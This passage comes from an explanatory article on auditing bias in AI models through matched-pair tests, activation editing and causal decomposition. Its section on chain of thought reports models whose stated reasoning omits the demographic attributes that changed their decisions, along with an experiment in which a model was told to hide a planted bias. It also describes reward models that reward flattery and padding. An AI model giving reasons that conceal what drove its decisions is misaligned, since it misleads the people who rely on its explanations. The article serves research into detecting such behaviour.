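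The synthetic faces also have problems. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard, which may be why long hair didn't raise the error rate for men. The regression could adjust for beards because the researchers had ratings for them, but nobody had rated earrings, which the generator tended to add when it changed a dark-skinned man into a woman. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign that a face was female, the earrings would have reduced errors on darker-skinned women and could have hidden a real effect of skin tone. The generator also produced mostly White-looking faces unless the researchers steered it toward others, so its dark-skinned faces may be less varied than real ones.

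The experiment also didn't test the commercial systems from *Gender Shades*. Balakrishnan and colleagues preferred classifiers that other researchers could rebuild, because a company can change its product without notice. But two classifiers can make similar errors for different reasons, so the result for hair may not explain the commercial systems' errors. Even if hair length fully explained their errors, those systems would still have misclassified up to a third of the darker-skinned women.

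### Biases that language models do not mention

Text is easier to edit than photographs. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can compare this reasoning with the test result. If changing an applicant's religion changes the decision but the reasoning doesn't cite religion, the stated reasons are incomplete.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases, which they call unverbalised biases. Their pipeline works like this:

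1. An algorithm sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application for each concept, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or reverses it. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for other differences.
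3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a concept as a factor in more than 30% of them, the pipeline drops that concept because it isn't hidden.
4. The model then decides on both versions of each application, in growing batches. The pipeline drops a concept if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped, or if it has almost no chance of reaching significance.
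5. A concept counts as an unverbalised bias if it passes these filters and McNemar's test finds a significant effect.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs where the decision flipped. Let b be the number of applications that the model accepts only in the version that promotes the concept, and c the number it accepts only in the other version. With n pairs in total,

effect size = (b − c) / n

test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

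The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary from one run to the next, so some decisions flip by chance. If the concept has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common.

In the loan task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with a majority religion. Across 2,500 pairs, the p-value was about one in a million. These figures imply that the decision flipped in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority one.

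Because the pipeline tests so many concepts, it uses a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms, dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, each would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many of the seven models had each type of unverbalised bias.

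| Task | In favour of women | In favour of ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish fluency (1) |
| Loan approval | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admission | 3 | 4 | None |

The pipeline reported 52 biases, counting different ways of testing the same attribute separately. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. A 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, which also edited models' internal activations, had found effects of 6 to 12 points on the same résumés.

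Every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence. Comparing models before and after that training could test this.

About a third of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems odd after such a strict test. This is likely because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method designed for two independent samples. This method ignores the pairing, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

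The list leaves out the largest effects because the models' reasoning mentioned them. Living near the job raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location in every flipped pair. Models can also cite an attribute often in one task and rarely in another, even when it affects their decisions in both. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test, where 79% of the responses cited it. In loan decisions, its effect was 2 to 5 points, and Gemma 3 12B's reasoning cited good English in only 1% of flipped pairs.

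### What a silent chain of thought shows

Arcuschin and colleagues give an example from Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions in which a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected it, citing possible fraud and an income "exceptionally high for a janitor". When the application described him as African American, the model approved it, citing the same income as a "strong income level". Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a person who read only one would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity mattered.

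A single pair like this is still weak evidence, because the decision might have flipped by chance. Chance flips also affect the 30% threshold, because the pipeline applies it to all flipped pairs, including those where the concept made no difference. In the religion test, about 130 decisions flipped against the overall trend. If these were chance flips, about 130 of the flips in the other direction probably were too, and religion would have decided only about 90 of the 350 flipped pairs, or 26%. Even if the reasoning had cited religion in all of those pairs and no others, the rate would have been below 30%, and the pipeline would have classified the bias as unverbalised.

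The actual rate was 12.4%, or about 43 pairs, so religion was still missing from the reasoning for at least half of the decisions that depended on it. The evidence is stronger for ethnicity. In a test of 1,490 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often. The p-value implies that about 150 pairs flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 in favour of the majority one. Ethnicity therefore decided about 90 of the 150, but the model's reasoning mentioned it in only 1.7% of flipped pairs, or two or three pairs.

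Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In the ethnicity test, the stated reasons omitted something that affected the decisions, but the test can't show how the omission came about. Ethnicity might have changed how the model weighed the income while it was reasoning, so that the reasoning produced the decision but was itself biased. Or the model might have reached a decision first and then written reasons to fit it. The test also doesn't show deliberate concealment, which would require evidence that the model represented ethnicity as a reason and suppressed it.

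The pipeline counts a concept as cited even when the model's reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant. If the reasoning falsely stated that religion played no part in a decision, the pipeline would therefore drop the concept, although a false denial is arguably worse than silence. This matters for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose reasoning mentioned demographic attributes far more often than the other models' reasoning did. In one university admissions test, its reasoning cited race in 67.5% of unedited applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and often treated race as a point in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted such attributes and called them irrelevant. The small number of unverbalised biases found in Grok therefore doesn't show that it had few biases overall.

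Training a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. When a prompt contained an artificial hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged its influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same difference in loan decisions by comparing QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base. QwQ-32B's reasoning cited 96 of 99 influential concepts often enough to exceed the threshold, and the ordinary model's reasoning cited 104 of 107. Each model had three unverbalised biases, though not the same three. An explicit hint may be easier for a model to report than an association it learned in training.

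These results all depend on a language model that judges whether the reasoning cites a concept. It agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 responses. Its errors were mostly finding citations that weren't there, which would hide real biases. The researchers also planted biases by instructing a model to favour certain loan applicants. When they told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning, the pipeline detected the bias in 34 of 40 cases. In the other six, the judge model counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the concept.

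### Edits that change more than intended

The two versions in a matched-pair test should differ only in the attribute being tested, but language models often change more than that when they edit. In a test of whether attending a prestigious school mattered, the applicant had a bachelor's degree from Harvard in one version and a two-year degree from a community college in the other, so any effect could have come from the level of the degree. Edits that shortened résumés also removed achievements, and edits that made applicants seem older also gave them more experience.

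The pipeline rates up to 100 pairs for each concept on a five-point scale and keeps the concept only if at least 75% of those pairs score 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 concepts, including all three versions of résumé length. In a check of 75 pairs, 80% of a human judge's ratings were within one point of the model's.

Some doubtful edits still got through. In a published example for formal tone, the casual application asks for money to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one describes a holiday for the applicant's family. The model might have responded to the mention of family as well as the tone. Some edits for race added membership of a historically Black fraternity. Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided group memberships because a membership can convey more than race.

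The Spanish result is similarly ambiguous, since the edit might have signalled a useful skill or an ethnic background. Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on four other models, using 200 pairs for each language. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that ethnic associations contribute to the Spanish effect, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the Spanish edits also added experience translating documents, which is itself a qualification.

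Rewriting the pairs from scratch is another useful check. The researchers did this three times for nine hiring concepts on Gemma 3 12B. The direction of each effect stayed the same, and the sizes typically varied by less than a point. The four concepts the pipeline had previously reported as biases had an average effect of 1.6 points, but the five it had not reported averaged 2.0, so a concept's absence from the pipeline's list is weak evidence that it has no effect.

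### Text classifiers and reward models

Matched pairs can also test shortcuts unrelated to a person's identity. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspected patterns out of text to study classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. The pattern must be associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. After each edit, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model checks that the correct answer has not changed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the correct answer was unchanged in 94.

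Ten patterns passed the statistical checks. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of its associated label for nine of the ten in BERT, an older language model, and for six in its successor, RoBERTa. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high, but neither model relied on this pattern.

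In classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, none of the 13 patterns the researchers could test had a significant effect. They expected this, because words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. But the edits had to preserve the correct label, so they may have replaced one word of praise with another. In that case, the result would show only that the classifiers didn't depend on particular words. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

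The tested patterns can also help repair a model. In a classifier for toxic comments, six of the ten patterns included words for identities such as religions or ethnic groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine patterns to balance the data, then retrained the last layer of BERT. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59% to 72% without using any demographic labels.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) applies a similar test to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A bias in a reward model can therefore spread to the models trained with it. Given two answers to the same question, an explainer model proposes reasons why one scored higher, such as more confident wording. A second model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the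 score and removing it lowers the score.

The researchers used the results of these tests to train the explainer. On one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. A pass isn't conclusive, because rewriting a high-scoring answer may lower its score whatever the edit was meant to remove. Making unrelated edits of similar size would show how often this happens.

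From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six features that might raise a score without improving the answer:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own details
- covering more than the user asked about
- confident wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

They added these features to worse answers and retrained three reward models to keep preferring the better ones. One model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, while retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%. The model that started with the highest score gained only 1.1 points, from 76.9% to 78.0%, and ordinary data raised it to 77.6%.

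## Tracing a bias inside the network

Matched-pair tests compare only a model's outputs. Researchers with access to a network's internals can also study its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They often find information about race or sex there, as expected, because a model that reads a name will probably represent what the name suggests. It is harder to show that this information affects the model's decisions.

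### From finding information to changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute, such as an applicant's sex, from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the attribute, but the network may not use it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection and adds that it can be hard to separate what the network has learned from what the probe has learned.

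To test whether the information matters, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. They first need to know which change in the activations corresponds to the attribute. The usual method is to run many inputs from two groups through the network, average one layer's activations for each group, and subtract:

d = (1/n_A) Σ h(x) − (1/n_B) Σ h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for input x. The first sum runs over the n_A inputs from group A and the second over the n_B inputs from group B. Dividing this difference of means by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The product h · u, called the projection, measures how far an input's activations lie towards group A.

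Suppose the average projection is 12 for men and 8 for women, so the midpoint m is 10. One woman's application has a projection of 7. The table shows three ways to edit the model's activations for her application.

| Method | Edited activations | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards men | h + αd, with α = 1 | 11 |
| Ablation | h − (h · u)u | 0 |
| Affine editing | h − (h · u − m)u | 10 |

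Steering moves the activations along the direction, and α sets how far. Ablation and affine editing give every application the same projection, so later layers can't use it to tell men from women. In this example, ablation sets the projection to zero, which is far from anything the network normally computes. Affine editing sets it to 10, which lies between the two groups, so it can do less damage to the model's other abilities. Neither edit removes information about sex that lies in other directions.

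### Early work on gender bias

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a particular part of a network. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After the words "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change:

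total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To find a component's share of this effect, they combined values from the two sentences. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the component the value it has when the sentence contains "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its "nurse" value. A component with a large indirect effect is a mediator, like the credit file in the earlier missing bank branch story.

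Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, which control how much each word draws on other words. They used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, and swapped "she" for "he". In a small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers.

Some of the total effect in the nurse example comes from ordinary grammar. If the model had been neutral about nurses, with a ratio of 1, replacing "nurse" with "man" would still have raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 12. A component that carries the effect may therefore be processing the meaning of "man" and have little to do with a stereotype about nurses.

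Race may be harder to locate than gender. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models' internals, cites an experiment in which racial information was more scattered across the early and middle layers.

### Removing a bias in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to remove a bias in models' outputs by editing the models' activations. They varied the names on 111 real IT résumés to suggest applicants of different races and sexes, then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

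These instructions seemed to work with short prompts. The gap between Black and White applicants was at most about 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black or female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

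Three commercial models still had gaps of similar size after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's company description, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

To edit the open-weight models, the researchers calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. They scaled the directions to allow for how much each activation normally varies, then applied affine editing at every layer and every position in the text. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests, and usually below 1 point. They couldn't try this method on the commercial models because it requires access to the activations.

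The edit also worked on résumés that signalled race through a college instead of a name. Some listed an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed one at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges until the researchers edited the race direction. A college's name also suggests prestige and location, but editing a direction calculated from other signals of race would be unlikely to remove their effects.

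The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The researchers had first tried ablation, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This experiment is much better evidence than a probe, because the bias shrank when the researchers removed the group signal. It doesn't show where in the network the signal enters the decision, because they edited every layer at once. The edit would also have removed anything else that differed along the same directions.

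In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured how such a signal changes from layer to layer. Their tests covered 177 occupations. After alignment training, which adapts a model to human preferences, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

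The researchers compared versions of one model, Olmo-3 32B, from before and after alignment training. They estimated how strongly each attribute pushed the decision towards hiring at each layer. Training made little difference in the early layers. By the last layer, it had increased the push towards hiring by 0.44 for being Black and 0.27 for being female, and reduced it by 0.08 for being disabled. These changes are in the same direction as the biases in the models' decisions. But averaged over all layers, the change for disability was slightly positive. Yet alignment training worsened the penalty for disabled candidates across the ten pairs of models that Wang and colleagues compared. An auditor's conclusion can therefore depend on which layers they measure.

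### A race feature in medical models

A difference of means requires someone to choose two groups. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features without being told what to look for. It is a small network that turns the activations h into a much longer list of features f, few of them active at once, and then reconstructs h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − reconstruction of h from f‖² + λ Σ |f_j|

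The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. People or language models then describe each feature from the text that activates it most strongly.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found that these descriptions depend heavily on the text. A feature with the published description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often activated on mentions of heart-valve replacements in hospital notes, so they wrote new descriptions based on medical text.

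They then looked for features related to race in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or White from the features that the patient's discharge notes activated. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature concerned African-American identity. In the smaller model, this feature also activated on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The larger model had similar associations.

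To see whether the feature affected outputs, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. For each summary, the models output the patient's race and a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

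The researchers describe this as manipulating only the patient's race, but the feature also activates on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as changing the patient's apparent race. Changing the stated race in the summaries and asking the same question would help separate these two effects.

Removing the feature worked fairly well on a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared removing the feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

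| Condition | Model size | Unedited | With instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The results were much weaker on realistic tasks, in which the models judged a patient's risk of a condition from clinical notes or decided whether to give pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace stated the patient's race in otherwise identical text, compared the log odds of "yes", and found a significant racial gap in all five tests. But removing seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one changed the models' overall preference between "yes" and "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9%.

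The racial gap narrowed slightly in two of the tests, by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids and by 0.03 from 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, race is spread across the network and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing more features could also remove medical information the model needs.

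### Equal mortgage decisions, different activations

A model can also contain information about applicants' group membership when its decisions show no gap between groups. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same financial details, but one name suggested a White applicant and the other a Black applicant. The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the White applicant in 12 and the Black applicant in 10.

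The activations for the paired applications still differed. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged this difference at each layer to get a race vector. Its length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race while suppressing its influence on decisions. However, the race vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so its growth between those layers seems to reflect larger activations in general rather than a greater emphasis on race.

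The researchers then added multiples of the race vector to 32 White-named applications that the model had approved, pushing them towards the Black average. Adding 40 times the vector in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing denied Black-named applications towards the White average rarely produced approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering was most effective on Black-named applications instead, and in Llama 3.1 8B, it made the answers incoherent.

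As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that race matters more than other differences between names. But a shorter vector multiplied by the same number produces a smaller change, so comparing vectors of equal length would be a stricter test.

A similar problem affects another of their results. When they added the race vector from layer 46 at layer 24, 10 times its natural size was enough to flip all 32 decisions. They treat this as evidence that the late-layer signal is still relevant to decisions. But the vector from layer 46 is longer than the one from layer 24, so a smaller multiple of it isn't necessarily a smaller change to the activations.

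Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers for a feature that represented race, using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, but found none. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to separate it.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, also compared internal signals with outputs. They calculated a competence direction from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then asked three open-weight models questions from 20 professions, adding a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". They measured the reading level of the answers and the projection onto the competence direction.

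The projections varied between demographic groups more than the reading levels did. For example, Gemma-2 2B had higher projections for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs miss some biases. But they also report no significant differences by gender or race, and they don't make clear whether this applies to the projections, the reading levels or both. The clearest bias concerned income, and it also appeared in the answers.

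Steering along the competence direction also changed hiring decisions. In Gemma-2 2B, steering towards higher competence raised the share of applicants the model would hire from 50% to 75%, and steering towards lower competence reduced it to 25%. In Gemma-2 9B, steering towards lower competence reduced the share from 78% to 53%, but steering towards higher competence had no effect. A direction that isn't about race can therefore produce a one-sided response like the one in the mortgage experiment, so such a response is weak evidence that a model treats two racial groups differently.

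### Whether a signal normally matters

Steering shows that a signal can affect a decision, but not that it normally does. In the mortgage experiment, changing the name moved the activations by one race vector on average, and this left approval rates almost equal. The race vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at layer 24, so adding 40 race vectors changed the activations by about 40%. An ordinary application would be very unlikely to move them that far in this direction.

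In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested how much the size of the push matters. Their experiments weren't about bias. They gave two models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. The examples were correct in some prompts and had shuffled answers in others. They then edited the activations on the shuffled prompts to make the right answer more likely.

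For comparison, they copied activations from the correct prompt into one layer and every later layer, and counted the resulting improvement as 100%. The table shows how much of that improvement other edits achieved.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
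| Activations copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

At their usual strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as large as the natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. When the researchers reduced the vectors to the natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. In Qwen, three comparison vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the task vector. So steering can produce the expected answer without recreating what the network normally does.

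Shih and colleagues chose these two tasks because steering worked well on them, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. A signal may also still matter even if a natural-sized change at one layer has no effect. Copying the natural activations into all the later layers did restore the right answers, which suggests that the network relied on information spread over several layers.

Large edits can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave unused. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with only two activations to show how edits can leave the normal range. Suppose the normal activations all lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and two inputs have activations (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r). Each number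 is normal by itself, but the point is √2 × r from the origin, which is outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including edits based on differences of means and reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, push activations outside their normal range. This shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it. But they built examples in which an edit produced the expected output by activating a pathway that normal inputs never use. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think the hypothesis was correct.

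A better test checks whether the rest of the network uses the edited value as it would use a natural one. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden value through a series of moves, then changed the value in the activations without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. An equivalent test for mortgages would replace the race signal in one application with the signal from its paired application. It would then check, across a range of incomes and credit scores, whether the decision changes as it does when the name changes.

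This test would mostly show no change in a model with no gap in its outputs, so Tripathy and Buckmann's idea that the model suppresses the signal needs different evidence. If a component does suppress it, disabling that component should create a gap between ordinary applications, even without an amplified race vector. If no such component exists, the model may represent race without using it in these decisions.

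The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment seemed almost unbiased until the researchers added ordinary details about a company. The same could happen with the mortgage model, so an auditor who finds a strong race signal that the model doesn't appear to use should try more varied and realistic applications before concluding that the signal is harmless.

### Biases that resist a simple edit

Edits along a single direction work better for some biases than for others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this on five reward models. They calculated a difference of means from pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as length, and ablated that direction in the last layer before the model computed its score.

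The edit reduced biases related to length and to expressions of uncertainty. Before the edit, the models' accuracy at preferring correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. The edit reduced this drop in all five models. It also reduced a bias towards answers in particular positions in a list, but only in three of the models. Applying all the edits together slightly lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

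The researchers also tested the edit for length bias by using a reward model to choose among 64 answers to the same mathematics question. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the top-scoring answer was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred confident wording when they could identify the correct answer. In one model, removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, which was already better calibrated, the same edit lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. A half-strength edit left that model's correlation unchanged.

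Sparse autoencoders can help with superficial biases too. In *SteerRM* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues studied reward models that gave higher scores to answers with headings, bullet points and other formatting. They compared 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, then removed the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. On the hardest part of a benchmark, where style often favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six models. Most of the features they linked to formatting were in the first few layers, where networks tend to process surface details. This may be why formatting was easier to isolate than race in the medical and mortgage experiments.

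Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Ablating a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree when the user was right. Users' suggestions are often correct, so a reward model should often favour answers that match them. The direction that carries the bias therefore also carries information the model needs. Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to simple edits, though mainly because they expect style to be mixed with content.

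## Splitting a disparity into causal paths

Editing a network's activations can show whether a model uses information about group membership, but not how that information got into people's records. In the earlier lending example, a missing bank branch may have left people in East with thin credit files, in which case living there caused extra rejections. Or landlords in West may have turned away people who already had thin files, in which case it didn't. Both could have happened, and another lender might also penalise addresses in East. Causal decomposition tries to measure how much of a gap comes from each route.

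### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it may directly affect. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a simple diagram with four kinds of variable:

- A is group membership, such as living in East.
- Y is the decision or prediction.
- W stands for the mediators, which A may affect and which may affect Y.
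- Z stands for the confounders, which are associated with A without being effects of it, and which may affect both W and Y.

The direct effect follows the single arrow from A to Y. The indirect effect runs from A through W to Y, as in the bank story. (Vig and colleagues applied the same idea to the parts of a network.) The spurious effect is the part of the gap due to differences in Z between the groups, as in the landlord story.

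Group membership doesn't cause the "spurious" part of a gap, but that part can still be large. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires solely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company in their example hires every non-believer and no believers. Changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision, so the whole gap is spurious.

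### The causal explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim proved that the three effects account for the whole gap. One version of their causal explanation formula, for groups a₀ and a₁, is:

P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀) = DE(a₀, a₁ | a₁) − IE(a₁, a₀ | a₁) + SE(a₀, a₁)

P(y | a₁) is the share of group a₁ that gets the outcome y, such as a loan. The terms on the right are counterfactual, which means that they describe what would have happened if something had been different. Let y[a₀] mean that a person would get the loan if their group membership were a₀, and let W(a₀) be the values their mediators would then take. The terms are:

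DE(a₀, a₁ | a₁) = P(y[a₁, W(a₀)] | a₁) − P(y[a₀] | a₁)

IE(a₁, a₀ | a₁) = P(y[a₁, W(a₀)] | a₁) − P(y[a₁] | a₁)

SE(a₀, a₁) = P(y[a₀] | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

The direct effect (DE) measures how much the lender's response to group membership itself matters for members of a₁, with their mediators set to the values they would have had in a₀. The indirect effect (IE) holds that response fixed and measures the effect of switching the mediators from their a₁ values to their a₀ values. The formula subtracts the IE because this switch is away from a₁. The spurious effect (SE) compares the two groups with membership set to a₀ for everyone, so any remaining difference comes from the confounders.

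Substituting the definitions into the formula shows why the sum holds. P(y[a₁, W(a₀)] | a₁) and P(y[a₀] | a₁) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel, leaving P(y[a₁] | a₁) − P(y | a₀). For people already in a₁, y[a₁] is their actual outcome, so this difference is the observed gap.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with probability 0.2, plus 0.1 for members of a₁, plus 0.4 for anyone with a certain qualification. In a₀, 30% of people hold the qualification. In a₁, 60% do, because the schools open to them offer it more often. There are no confounders. The approval rates are:

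a₀: 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32

a₁: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54

The gap is 0.22. If only 30% of a₁ held the qualification, the lender would approve 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 of them. The direct effect is therefore 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10, and IE is 0.42 − 0.54 = −0.12. Subtracting IE from the direct effect gives the full gap, 0.10 − (−0.12) = 0.22.

Suppose the lender also adds 0.1 for applicants over 40, who make up 20% of a₀ and 70% of a₁. Age is a confounder, and it does not affect who holds the qualification. The approval rates rise to 0.34 and 0.61, and the gap widens to 0.27. If the members of a₁ lost their bonus and their extra qualifications but kept their ages, their approval rate would be 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.39. The spurious effect is the difference between this and the rate in a₀, 0.39 − 0.34 = 0.05. The direct and indirect parts are still 0.10 and 0.12.

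The split is less clear-cut when the effects interact. Ignoring age again, suppose the qualification adds 0.6 for members of a₁ and 0.4 for everyone else. The approval rates are then 0.66 and 0.32, a gap of 0.34. The formula above attributes 0.16 of this gap to the direct effect and 0.18 to the indirect effect. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version that reverses the direction of both effects, which attributes 0.22 to the direct effect and 0.12 to the indirect effect. The two splits correspond to different repairs, since a gap of 0.18 would remain if the lender applied the a₁ rule to everybody, and 0.12 if it applied the a₀ rule.

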